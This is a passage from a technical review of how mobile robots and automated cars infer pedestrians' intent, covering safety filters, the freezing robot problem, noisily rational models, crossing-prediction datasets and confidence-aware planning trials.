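| 1.6 m/s (brisk walk) | 1.92 m | 2.97 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.40 m | 3.45 m |
| 3 m/s (run) | 3.60 m | 4.65 m |

If a designer sets the threshold to include walking but exclude running, the robot starts braking at 2.97 m, which is 1.68 m too late for someone running at 3 m/s. The runner reaches the robot after about 0.7 s, when the robot is still moving at about 0.75 m/s, half its original speed. This happens even though the brakes, sensors and mathematics all work as intended.

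To be safe around the runner at the same 2.97 m separation, the robot would have to slow to 0.94 m/s. In the room with two doors, the robot starts 3.2 m from the person. If the person can only walk, the robot could drive straight at them at 1.5 m/s and still stop in time, but not if they might run.

An action outside the set does not always cause a collision. In this example, V is the actual separation minus D. At a separation of 3.5 m, a robot that guards against walkers has a V of 0.53 m, enough to cover someone approaching at up to about 2 m/s. At 2.97 m, V is zero, so there is no extra margin.

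How often the robot gets that close to the limit depends on the filter. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) describes a "last-resort" filter, which leaves the planner alone until V reaches zero and then takes over completely. This gives the planner the most freedom, but it also lets the robot operate with no margin for an action the designer left out, and the takeover can be abrupt.

Oh and colleagues use a smoother alternative, a control barrier function, which limits how much of its remaining margin a robot may use in one step. If the limit is 10%, a robot with a 1 m margin could lose at most 10 cm in the next step. The robot then approaches the safety limit gradually and may have some margin left when a person does something unexpected, although the guarantee still does not cover that action.

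### The freezing robot

Deployed machines have crashed because they guarded against too little, and have stopped needlessly because they guarded against too much. The best-known account of overcaution is the freezing robot problem, which Trautman and Krause (2010) described for robots in crowds in *Unfreezing the robot*. At the time, many researchers blamed the problem on predictions becoming less certain as the robot looks further ahead, so the obvious solution was to predict each person more accurately.

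Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that this would not be enough. He supposed that the robot knew everyone's future path exactly. The cost of a robot path, which counts its length and any collisions, then depends only on that path and the n known human paths:

J(robot path) = c(robot path, human path 1, …, human path n)

As n grows in a fixed floor area, human paths take up more of the free space, so the robot's best path gets worse. In a dense enough crowd, no good path remains. Uncertainty adds to the problem, because each person might then be in more places.

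Suppose two people, each 0.54 m across, walk side by side down a corridor 2 m wide. One is centred 0.5 m from the left wall and the other 0.5 m from the right. That leaves 0.46 m between them and 0.23 m between each person and the nearest wall. A robot 0.5 m wide coming the other way fits through none of these gaps, although the free width adds up to 0.92 m. If each person moved 10 cm towards the nearest wall, the robot could pass between them, but a robot that treats their paths as fixed would stop or turn back.

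A tighter likelihood threshold cannot always stop a robot from freezing. In Trautman's argument, the robot expects exactly one path from each person, so no threshold could make the set of allowed human actions any smaller, and the robot still freezes. Its model doesn't account for people responding to the robot. Trautman accepts that better predictions help in sparser crowds, where a free path exists for the robot to find.

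Freezing isn't always safe, either. Robots in this position sometimes make long evasive manoeuvres instead of stopping, and in one of Trautman's cafeteria runs the robot hit a wall while moving out of people's way.

A designer can also change what counts as failure. In *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021) studied a robot that helps people get dressed, a task that a planner may never finish if it avoids all contact. They count a state as safe if the robot is not touching the person or if any impact would be gentle enough. Their measure of impact rises with the relative velocity of the robot and the person, and with the mass of each. This definition suits slow work at close quarters but helps less in a corridor, where someone can walk into a stopped robot at 1.6 m/s.

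### Expecting people to make room

Trautman's solution was to model cooperation. He considered predicting how people would react to each path the robot might take, on the assumption that they would all give way. But he rejected this because it treats the robot as able to control the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He chose instead to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and to predict all the paths together:

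P(all paths) ∝ ψ × P(robot's path) × P(path 1) × … × P(path n)

Each path's own probability reflects where that person or the robot seems to be going. The factor ψ lowers the probability of combinations in which any two paths come close together. For each pair at each moment, it contains the term 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between the two, h sets how far the effect reaches and α sets its strength. With α at 0.99, the term is 0.01 when two paths meet, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths and follows its own part. In the corridor, both people might move over slightly in this combination while the robot goes between them.

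Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs in a busy university cafeteria. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his full version. At densities near one person per square metre, the full version performed about as well as people driving the robot by remote control. These results support modelling cooperation in similar crowds, but the model gives probabilities and offers no guarantee like the filter theorem's.

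In terms of the safety game, expecting cooperation removes actions in which the person doesn't make room from the allowed action set. If the person then takes one of those actions, the robot is in the same position as the one that met a runner. Trautman answers that the robot can correct this mistake by observing the person. As it gets closer to someone who isn't yielding, the evidence outweighs its expectation that they will, and it goes around them.

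That takes distance, however. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s close the gap by 1.55 m in half a second. If the robot needs half a second to detect whether the person is yielding, it has to start watching when the person is 4.52 m away to stop in time.

People may also cooperate less than such models assume. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 participants, two at a time, build towers of blocks in a 3.5 m by 3.5 m space while a robot moved among them. The robot and the participants each received a score for how much they did to avoid a coming collision, with negative scores for moving towards one. At the University of Michigan, the robot averaged 0.03 and the participants −0.04. At a laboratory in Toulouse, the averages were 0.18 and 0.02.

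The Toulouse robot weighed about 227 kg and the Michigan one 24.5 kg. Stratton and colleagues suggest that the smaller robot was easier to ignore, but they could not separate the effect of size from other differences between the sites. The participants also had a task to finish, and their robot was limited to 0.3 m/s, so these scores may not apply to people passing a faster robot in a corridor.

Someone may fail to make room for a robot because they haven't noticed it or because they don't care to help. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) groups both kinds of people together and gives the robot a yes-or-no estimate, learned from the person's actions, of whether they are aware of the danger. But a robot that always expects the worst can make people less cooperative. According to *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026),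 pedestrians quickly learn that they can push in front of a robot that stops for every obstacle, and the robot may then freeze as it gives way to each in turn.

Because the filter theorem holds for any planner, a designer can assume cooperation in the planner without assuming it in the filter. The planner steers the robot towards the gap that people will probably open, and the filter makes sure the robot can still stop if they don't. This preserves the safety guarantee, but the robot has to move slowly. Between two people standing a metre apart, it can be no more than half a metre from the nearer one. With the reaction time and braking rate from the stopping example, and a person who might step towards it at 1.6 m/s, the filter would limit the robot to about 0.14 m/s, even before allowing for the width of anyone's body.

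## Why intent has to be inferred, and what behaviour can reveal about it

A robot passing between two people could go faster than 0.14 m/s if it could rule out a sudden step towards it. How likely such a step is depends on what the people are trying to do. Someone about to leave the room might well take that step, but someone deep in conversation probably would not.

A pedestrian at a kerb is likely to step towards the road if they mean to cross, but unlikely to if they are waiting for a bus.

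Movement towards the road is a weaker clue several seconds before a crossing. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) used dashcam recordings from Toronto to compare people who crossed in front of a car with people who did not. Four seconds beforehand, 38% of the crossers were moving towards the road, but so were 30% of the others. Standing still distinguished the groups better (34% of crossers against 64% of the others), and so did a head turned towards the road (73% against 37%).

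### Two steps towards a door

With only two intents, the Bayesian update is easiest to follow as odds. If L and R are the intents to use the left-hand and right-hand doors, then:

b⁺(L) / b⁺(R) = b(L) / b(R) × P(u | x, L) / P(u | x, R)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. An action that is equally likely under both intents has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the belief unchanged, even if the action is unusual.

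The person in the room with two doors is 4 m from the far wall, and the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each door. Headings vary around the direction of the chosen door with a standard deviation of 45°, as before. The person walks 1 m straight towards the left-hand door. The directions to the two doors are only 41° apart, so the density of that heading is 0.51 if the person wants the left-hand door and still 0.33 if they want the other. The likelihood ratio is 1.52, so the odds go from 1 to 1.52 and the belief in the left-hand door rises to 0.60.

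After that metre, the directions to the doors are 52° apart. If the person walks another metre on the same line, the densities are 0.51 and 0.26, a ratio of 1.93, which raises the odds to 2.94 and the belief to 0.75. A third metre raises the belief to just under 0.90, with the person 1.3 m from the door.

This calculation counts each metre as one observation. If the robot observed the person ten times during the first metre and treated each observation as independent evidence, it would assign a probability of more than 98% to the left-hand door. But ten observations of one stride contain little more information than one, since a person stepping round a chair will be doing so in all ten. A robot with a fast camera can therefore become overconfident unless its designer allows for the repetition.

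The same arithmetic shows that a pedestrian's movement is weak evidence of whether they will cross several seconds later. In the test clips that Vinkestijn and You used for predictions four seconds ahead, 27% of the pedestrians crossed. From that starting figure, the probability of crossing rises only to 32% if the pedestrian is seen moving towards the road, and to 42% if their head is seen turned towards it.

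### The noisily rational model

The Gaussian headings work for walking to a door, but a designer needs something more general for people who steer cars or avoid furniture. Many use the noisily rational model, in which people choose actions with higher value for their goal more often, but not always. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, write it as:

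P(u | x, g) = exp(β Q(x, u; g)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′; g)), summed over the available actions u′

Q is the value of an action to someone with goal g, including what it leads to later. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly value affects choice. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always takes the one with the highest Q.

Suppose the person in the room wants the left-hand door and can walk 1 m in one of four directions. Let Q be minus the distance that remains to the door afterwards, in metres. The model then gives these probabilities:

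| β | Towards the left door | Straight ahead | Towards the right door | Straight back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 36% | 33% | 26% | 5% |
| 5 | 53% | 35% | 11% | 0.003% |
| 20 | 84% | 16% | 0.2% | almost 0 |

The choice of β therefore affects the allowed action set as much as the likelihood threshold does. With a threshold of 1%, the robot guards against the person turning back if β is 1 and ignores the possibility if β is 5.

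β also affects how quickly the robot becomes confident about where a person is going. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the person is heading for the left-hand door, one step towards that door raises the belief to 0.58 if β is 1, to 0.82 if β is 5, and to 0.998 if β is 20. A designer who assumes that people are more purposeful than they are will build a robot that becomes too confident on too little evidence. Some robots estimate β while they run and use it as a measure of confidence in the model.

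Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists use the same formula but interpret the noise differently. In economists' models, each person always picks the best action, for reasons the observer can only partly see. For example, someone who walks round a wet patch that the robot has not detected is behaving sensibly, but the detour looks like noise to the robot.

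People also make systematic errors. Someone might always follow the wall out of habit, and a robot using a noisily rational model would treat each step as new evidence of where they want to go. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that repeated errors of this kind distort the inference. Their main result is that behaviour cannot determine both what people want and how they choose, so a robot cannot fix the problem by learning both from behaviour.

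### Wants and rationality cannot be separated

They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action by how much the person values it, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The behaviour is a policy π, a rule that gives the person's action in every state. Any pair with p(R) = π explains what the person does. They prove that every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward.

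Suppose someone always walks to the left-hand door. All of these explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| To reach the left-hand door | They take actions that get them there |
| To stay away from the left-hand door | They take the worst action for what they want |
| Nothing | They follow a fixed routine |
| To make exactly the movements they make | They take whichever action is most rewarding now |

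Watching for longer does not help, because the four explanations predict the same movements in every state. This ambiguity is worse than the one that remains when a person is known to choose well. In that case, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines the reward up to a term that depends on the state. For example, someone who values only arriving at the door and someone who also values each metre of progress can walk identically. Observing a rational person in enough different environments can resolve this second kind of ambiguity.

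A robot that prefers simple explanations will not necessarily choose the first one in the table, even if it seems the most natural. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any explanation yields π with one short extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than π itself. The fixed routine and the person who values their own movements each take only a few more instructions than π, so they are among the shortest explanations possible.

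A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify which mistakes they make and how large those mistakes are. A program can also turn a sensible account into its opposite with only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. Preferring simpler accounts therefore barely helps to distinguish someone who wants the left-hand door from someone who wants to avoid it but always chooses it by mistake.

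The proof assumes a programming language in which these basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are longer, and support this with evidence such as people's disagreements about what counts as rational. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they choose, and that no observation could supply them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) adds that people mostly make such assumptions without noticing, for example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry.

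The noisily rational model contains one of these assumptions. If β and Q both change sign, βQ stays the same and so does every predicted action. A designer who requires β to be positive is therefore assuming, without support from the data, that people tend to act in favour of their goals. This assumption seems safe for someone walking to a door.

### What a robot needs to know

A robot that only has to avoid the person can ignore much of this. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the person's policy, π, and can predict every action perfectly. That observer still doesn't know what the person wants, which matters if the robot is trying to help, say by holding a door. For collision avoidance, it makes no difference whether someone walks to the left-hand door because they want to or despite wanting another, since the robot has to avoid the same movement.

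A real robot, however, does not have access to π. It has usually observed a person for a few seconds in one place, and several explanations can fit those seconds but predict different behaviour afterwards. Suppose one person is walking to the left-hand door because their office is behind it, and another because it looks like the quickest way out. If someone then parks a trolley in front of the door, the first person would probably wait or push the trolley aside, while the second might turn sharply to the right, across the robot's path. The robot can cause the same kind of change by moving into someone's way.

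*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can still predict about an AI system's behaviour when its setting changes. The paper assumes that the system picks what it believes is the best action and has learned the true effects of its actions in the setting where people observed it. In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different internal models fit everything the observer has recorded, but the system would now prefer the first treatment under one model and the second under the other, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

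In other cases the observer can rule out an action from past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when this is possible, and it is easier to meet if the new circumstances were common in the data. A robot also rules out actions when it leaves them out of the allowed action set. The mathematics does not carry over directly, since people are not reliably optimal, but it suggests that a robot has least reason to drop an action in situations unlike those in which it has watched people.

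### Predictors that never mention intent

A designer could train a neural network on recordings to predict the next few seconds of a person's movement from the last few, without specifying any goals, rewards or values of β. This approach is reasonable and often accurate, but by the rules of probability the network's output still equals an average over intents, weighted by how likely each one is. The network learns only the average, so the weights are implicit, and they depend on how often people in the recordings went each way. If 95% of them used the left-hand door, the network will start out strongly favouring that door, and may still favour it at lunchtime even though the right-hand door leads to the canteen. A designer who modelled intent explicitly could keep the probability of the right-hand door from falling below, say, 20%, but a network trained only on movement has no such number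 to adjust.

Intent can also re-enter through the training labels. PIE and JAAD, two widely used collections of dashcam recordings, originally described a pedestrian's action only as "standing" or "walking". *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) expanded these labels into seven categories to make them more informative about intent. The new categories include "waiting" and "going towards" the crossing point, but a person who is waiting may look identical to one who is standing.

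According to Rawat and Rust, a model of behaviour alone can predict the effect of a change if past data contain enough variation of the same kind. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that economists could not predict the effect of a lower tax from past sales, so they estimated what buyers wanted and used that to calculate how buyers would respond. A model that predicts people's movements from past recordings has the same weakness in a building whose layout differs from those in the recordings.

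Crossing prediction offers some evidence that models transfer better to new data when they use signs of planning as well as movement and position. Vinkestijn and You retrained several published models on the PIE dataset and tested them on both PIE and another dataset, JAAD. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen crosser a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When predicting four seconds ahead, two models that rely on movement and position scored 0.83 and 0.82 on PIE but 0.47 and 0.55 on JAAD. A model that also used signs of planning, such as head direction and traffic lights, scored 0.78 on PIE and 0.63 on JAAD. The JAAD test had only 59 clips at that range, so the gap between 0.63 and 0.55 could be chance, though the fall from 0.83 to 0.47 is less likely to be.

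### How long it takes to identify an intent

Bansal and colleagues calculate this using the joint state of position and the robot's belief. They let the person take any action whose probability under their true intent meets a threshold, then compute the earliest and latest times at which the robot's belief can reach a chosen level. The earliest time occurs when every movement is as informative as possible, and the latest when every movement is as ambiguous as the threshold allows.

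In their example, the robot has to tell a purposeful walker from an erratic one. The purposeful walker goes straight, with a standard deviation of about 6° in heading, while the erratic one picks any heading with equal probability. The person is in fact purposeful, but the robot initially gives this a probability of only 0.1. That probability reaches 0.9 after 3.2 seconds if the person walks exactly straight, but takes 11.2 seconds to do so if they keep veering about 15° off the line.

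The upper figure exists only because of the threshold. An erratic walker has a density of 0.16 per radian at every heading. Bansal and colleagues allowed the purposeful walker only headings with a density of at least 0.3, so every allowed heading was evidence of purpose. With a threshold of 0.1, the person could keep choosing headings that were equally likely for a purposeful or an erratic walker, and the robot might never determine which kind of walker it was facing.

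These times are specific to the example, and telling two doors apart may take more or less time. They are still long for a small room. The person in the two-door example, walking at 1 m/s, reaches a door in 4.3 seconds. If inference took 11.2 seconds, they would have left before the robot was confident which door they were heading for.

A robot has to guard against the likely actions under every intent it has not ruled out, until the longest time it might need to infer the person's intent has passed. Bajcsy and colleagues applied this to an automated car turning left at a junction without traffic lights, where an oncoming human driver might go straight on or turn. A contingency plan avoids both possibilities up to a branching time, then splits into two plans that each avoid only one. In simulations, they compared a plan that guarded against both throughout, plans that branched after 0.33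 seconds, and plans that branched after the longest time the car might need to become 90% sure of either manoeuvre.

| When the car stops guarding against both | Starting belief | Distance left to its goal | Smallest gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| After 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| After 0.33 s | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| After 0.33 s | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
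| After the worst-case time | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| After the worst-case time | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| After the worst-case time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

A negative gap means that the cars overlapped. Branching early was dangerous unless the car started with the right belief, and it did not get the car much closer to its goal. Waiting for the worst-case time kept the average gap above half a metre whatever the starting belief. The gaps varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.8 m, so the averages don't show that every run was safe.

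The worst-case time also depends on which actions are allowed, because the simulated driver could take only steering actions with a probability of at least 0.27 under their true intent. A real driver who hesitates, or starts one manoeuvre and then changes to the other, may keep the car uncertain for longer than the calculated time. The car would then stop guarding against the wrong manoeuvre too early.

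Intent is harder to identify in some places than in others. In a simulated bookshop, Bajcsy and colleagues calculated how soon a robot could detect that someone was not heading for the door it expected. Even when the person moved in the most informative way, this took between 0.9 and 2.7 seconds. Detection was fastest in the open space near the door, where a person can walk directly away from it. In a cramped corner, the few movements that avoid the shelves could lead either to the door or elsewhere. Bajcsy and colleagues recommend that robots be more cautious around people in tight spaces, although these spaces also leave a robot the least room to manoeuvre.

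A good starting estimate can shorten the wait. In the same shop, the robot tried to learn how much a person cared about reaching their goal versus avoiding obstacles. If it first assumed they mostly wanted to avoid obstacles, it needed at least 4.7 seconds to learn that they were mostly heading for the goal. Shelves blocked the person's direct path, so at first both kinds of people would walk round them. From a better starting estimate, the robot could learn any other balance in under 2.2 seconds.

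### How datasets label intention

To test whether a robot infers intent correctly, researchers need to know the true intent. In laboratory studies of reaching movements, they can tell a participant what to do and check observers' guesses against the instruction. Nobody knows for certain what a pedestrian in a street recording intended, so researchers who build datasets from such recordings rely on substitutes for the true intent.

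*Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) explains how the two main datasets obtained their intention labels. For PIE, viewers watched clips and judged whether each pedestrian wanted to cross the street, and the researchers averaged their answers. For JAAD, annotators labelled every bystander they considered irrelevant to the car as not intending to cross, and everyone else as intending to cross. Rasouli and Kotseruba regard the PIE labels as estimates rather than the truth, and the JAAD labels as too biased to use.

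They also found that most papers on "intention prediction" predict actions, usually whether the person crosses in front of the car. In the PIE dataset, viewers judged that about 70% of the pedestrians meant to cross, but only 28% crossed in front of the car. Many of the others who seemed to want to cross may have been waiting for the car to pass, or may have crossed somewhere else. A record of what pedestrians did does not show that someone waiting for a gap could step out if the car slows down.

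Rasouli and Kotseruba trained four existing models to reproduce the viewers' judgements, and the best was 76% accurate. About 75% of the test samples were labelled "means to cross", so a program that always gave that answer would have been almost as accurate.

For *PSI*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2021) collected more detailed judgements by showing experienced drivers videos of 196 encounters in which the car and the pedestrian would have collided if neither had changed speed or direction. Between 9 and 24 people watched each video and marked, frame by frame, whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car. Sometimes everyone agreed, and sometimes the viewers split into two or three groups over the same frame. A robot might do well to keep such disagreements in its belief about the pedestrian's intent instead of settling them by a vote.

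Jing and colleagues also separate a general plan to cross the road, which tends to last, from the intention to go now, which can change from moment to moment. A car needs both, because the general plan indicates who might step out at some point and the immediate intention indicates whether the car has to brake.

### How well current systems predict crossings

In the standard test of crossing prediction, which *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) follows, a model watches a pedestrian for 0.53 seconds and predicts whether they will cross one to two seconds later. In one of the best recent results, the model in *MTF-Net* (2026) was right 93% of the time on both the PIE and JAAD datasets, but it missed 11% of the people who crossed in PIE and 12% in JAAD.

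Accuracy also depends on which pedestrians the test includes. The model in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) scored 91% on the full JAAD dataset but 74% on the pedestrians whose behaviour the annotators had described in detail. According to *ACIT* (2025), that smaller group has 495 crossers and 191 non-crossers, while the full set adds 2,100 people who did not cross. Always predicting "will cross" would score 72% on the smaller group, and always predicting "will not cross" would score 82% on the full set. The model is therefore only slightly better than a fixed answer on the smaller group, for whom a prediction matters most.

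*Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) tested a network on the larger version of the PSI dataset, in which viewers had labelled whether pedestrians intended to cross. The network detected 81% of the cases labelled as intending to cross, and about a quarter of its predictions of intent to cross were wrong. A car that removed crossing from its allowed action set whenever the network predicted "not crossing" would be unprepared for nearly one in five of the cases labelled as intending to cross.

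The difference in how crossing and non-crossing pedestrians move appears only in the last two seconds, which is often too late to be useful. Vinkestijn and You calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds between 30 and 70 km/h. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018) had already warned that trajectory alone is an unreliable guide to intention.

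Head direction should help, because people turn their head and eyes towards a new direction before they turn their body. Vinkestijn and You built their model, which combines images with movement, around such cues. It reached an AUC of 0.89 on PIE at three seconds and 0.84 at four. But removing the instruction to check the pedestrian's head and gaze made almost no difference to the image-based part. Removing the car's own speed lowered that part's AUC the most, from 0.78 to 0.70 at four seconds.

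One likely reason is that the cars in the recordings had human drivers, who slow down for people they expect to cross. A model that takes the car's braking as input can therefore make use of the driver's judgement. An automated car has no human driver to provide that judgement, and if it used its own speed to predict whether a pedestrian would cross, it could end up treating its decision not to brake as a sign that nobody was about to cross.

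Robots that touch people have more evidence of intent. Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025), in *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, review methods that combine posture and gaze with physiological signals and the forces a person applies. They want the robot's controller to receive both an estimate of intent and a well-calibrated measure of the estimate's uncertainty, so that it can be more careful when the estimate is unreliable.

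### Acting to find out

Besides watching, a robot can do something that people with different intents would respond to differently. Roboticists call this active information gathering. For example, a self-driving car might edge forward at a junction to see whether another driver reacts.

The difficulty is deciding how much effort to spend on this. Some planners add a reward for information to the robot's objective, and the designer then has to choose how much that reward counts. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, avoid the extra term by planning over the belief as well as the physical state. If V is the lowest expected cost from a given state x and belief b, and c is the cost of the next step, then:

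V(x, b) = min over u_R of { c(x, u_R) + expected value of V(x⁺, b⁺) }

The robot's action u_R affects what the robot observes next, and therefore its next belief b⁺. If a clearer belief would allow a better plan later, the minimisation favours actions that produce one. If knowing more would not change the plan, the robot does not act to gain information. Solving this exactly is impractical, so Hu and Fisac plan only a few steps ahead and consider a limited number of possible human responses.

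They tested the method in simulated driving, where the car did not know whether a human driver was attentive or which lane they preferred. Probing worked less well on a driver who preferred the left lane, because the car's actions influenced that driver less.

In *Safe Robot Planning Through Reachability Analysis of Human Behaviors*, a student project, Wang (2025) had a car make subtle movements at a junction to distinguish attentive drivers from distracted ones. These movements let the car estimate drivers' attentiveness faster and more accurately than passive observation did, and the car stayed within its safety constraints.

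In the room with two doors, the robot could roll a short way towards the person's left. Someone who wants the left-hand door and has noticed the robot might then slow down or change course, while someone heading for the right-hand door would have no reason to. People can also make their own intent clearer. Bajcsy and colleagues calculated that a person reveals a goal on the left most quickly by swinging left early instead of taking the most direct route, though someone with a reason to hide their goal could do the opposite.

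A safety filter can check a probing movement like any other action, so that the robot probes only when it is far enough away to stop. The person's reaction may still be hard to interpret. A driver who doesn't react when the robot car edges forward may be distracted, or may have seen the car and decided that it will stop.

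## Trials with robots near walking people

Someone who steps round a spilt coffee looks erratic to a robot that has not detected the spill. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) designed a planner that treats such unexpected movements as evidence that its model of the person is failing. They tested it on recordings of people walking. Later trials put robots in a room with up to five people.

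### Confidence in the model

In the noisily rational model, the coefficient β sets how reliably people choose the best action for their goal. Fisac and colleagues keep the formula but interpret β as the robot's confidence in the model. β is high when the model has been predicting this person well and low when it hasn't, whether because the person is wandering or because they know something the robot does not. The robot assigns probabilities to about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule after each movement. Between updates it makes the probabilities slightly more even, so that older movements count for less.

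Suppose the robot in the room with two doors has only the left-hand door in its model and initially assigns equal probability to β = 0 and β = 5. For a person 4 m from the far wall, the probabilities calculated earlier give a step towards the left-hand door a 25% chance if β is 0 and a 53% chance if β is 5. Observing that step raises the robot's probability for β = 5 from 0.50 to 0.68. A step towards the right-hand door has a 25% chance if β is 0 and an 11% chance if β is 5, so observing that step instead lowers the probability to 0.31. The robot then spreads its predictions over more directions and gives the person more room, without having to infer that there is a second door.

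This is useful because no designer can list everything a person might be doing. Fisac and colleagues give the examples of someone looking for a misplaced object and someone pacing while on the phone.

### Sixteen walkers and a simulated quadcopter

For the main test, 16 people walked 48 paths, 16 paths in each of three settings, while motion-capture cameras recorded their positions about 235 times a second. Fisac and colleagues replayed each recording in a simulation in which a quadcopter flew to a set position in the same space. The quadcopter rejected any plan with a calculated collision probability above 1%. Flying over the person at any height counted as a collision, so the quadcopter could not avoid one by climbing.

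The trials compared the adaptive planner with two planners that kept β fixed. One used a β of 0.05, which amounts to hardly trusting the model, and the other used 10, which amounts to trusting it whatever the person does.

| Setting | What the robot did not know | Distance kept from the person | Time to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight walk to a known goal | Nothing relevant | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
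| The same walk with a coffee spill in the way | The spill | Largest with adaptive confidence | Shortest with adaptive confidence |
| Walk to two known goals, then back to the start | That the start was also a goal | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with adaptive confidence |

Fisac and colleagues had expected the robot with low confidence to be slower than the others when the person walked predictably, but it did about as well (first row).

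They conclude that adaptive confidence made the robot safer and more efficient with both unmodelled obstacles and unmodelled goals. For the unmodelled goal, their results support only the claim of greater efficiency, so the evidence for greater safety comes from 16 walks round one spill. The recorded people also could not react to the quadcopter, which existed only in the simulation. This matched the planner's assumption that people ignore the robot, but it meant that the test could not show what happens when they don't. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter around a person, as a demonstration.

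### Why a 1% threshold does not guarantee a 1% risk

To check a plan, the robot takes each future moment in turn and adds up the probabilities of all the positions in which the person might touch it. It allows for the furthest that wind or imperfect control could push it off course, so the figure for a single moment errs on the side of caution. The figure for the whole plan errs the other way, because this planner, like Bajcsy's, uses only the riskiest moment:

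P(collision during the plan) ≈ max over τ of P(collision at time τ)

The exact probability of completing the plan safely is a product of one factor per moment. Each factor is the probability of no collision at that moment, given no collision at the moments already counted. Fisac and colleagues keep the factor for the riskiest moment and set the rest to 1. In effect, they assume that a person who is not in the way at the riskiest moment won't be in the way at any other.

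Suppose a person might cut across the robot's path at any of five moments. Each crossing has a probability of 0.9% and would cause a collision at that moment only. The planner calculates a risk of 0.9% and accepts the plan, although the true risk under its model is 4.5%.

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and, like Bajcsy, rely on frequent replanning to compensate. Replanning works only if the robot can still get out of the way. Their quadcopter flew at up to 0.25 m/s in each direction, while the people walked at about 1 m/s.

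### A person who walks between the goals

A robot that adjusts its confidence becomes more careful only after it observes something surprising. Bansal and colleagues' δ-likely actions can cover some surprises from the start, because any action above the threshold counts fully, however poorly it fits the known goals.

In a simulation, a person walked to a third goal, midway between the two in the robot's model. The robot started with a belief of 0.5 in each known goal. When it planned around the positions that a full Bayesian prediction considered likely, it hit the person because, as in the noticeboard example, the prediction gave too little probability to the space between the goals. When the robot planned around the δ-likely actions, it went round the person safely.

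Bansal and colleagues then ran the scenario with a participant and a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled research robot, and report that the results agreed with the simulation. They don't say how many runs they made or how close the robot came to the participant, so the test shows that the method can work on a real robot, but not how reliably. The simulated collision is the stronger result, since one case is enough to show that a Bayesian prediction can fail when the true goal is missing.

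### Faster predictions among more people

*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) extended confidence-aware prediction to two robots and two people. The robots in such demonstrations had to move slowly because the predictions took so long to compute, according to *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026).

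Lu and colleagues simulate 8,192 walkers, each with its own goal and β, in parallel on a graphics processor and count where they end up, rather than calculating a probability for every possible position. Predicting ten steps for one person took 0.008 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for a plain version of the same method on an ordinary processor. In 2.5 seconds, a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.42 m/s would close a gap of 6 m.

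In one trial, up to five people walked between assigned goals in a 9.6 m by 5.4 m room while a wheeled robot patrolled it. The robot did not know which goal each person was heading for. It averaged 0.7 m/s among the people with one planner and reached 1.1 m/s with another.

At first the robot was too cautious around groups because the predictions covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues therefore gave fast walking a probability of almost zero for anyone the camera judged to be standing still. This shrinks the allowed action set, but people who are standing still do sometimes set off briskly, and the smaller set leaves that out.

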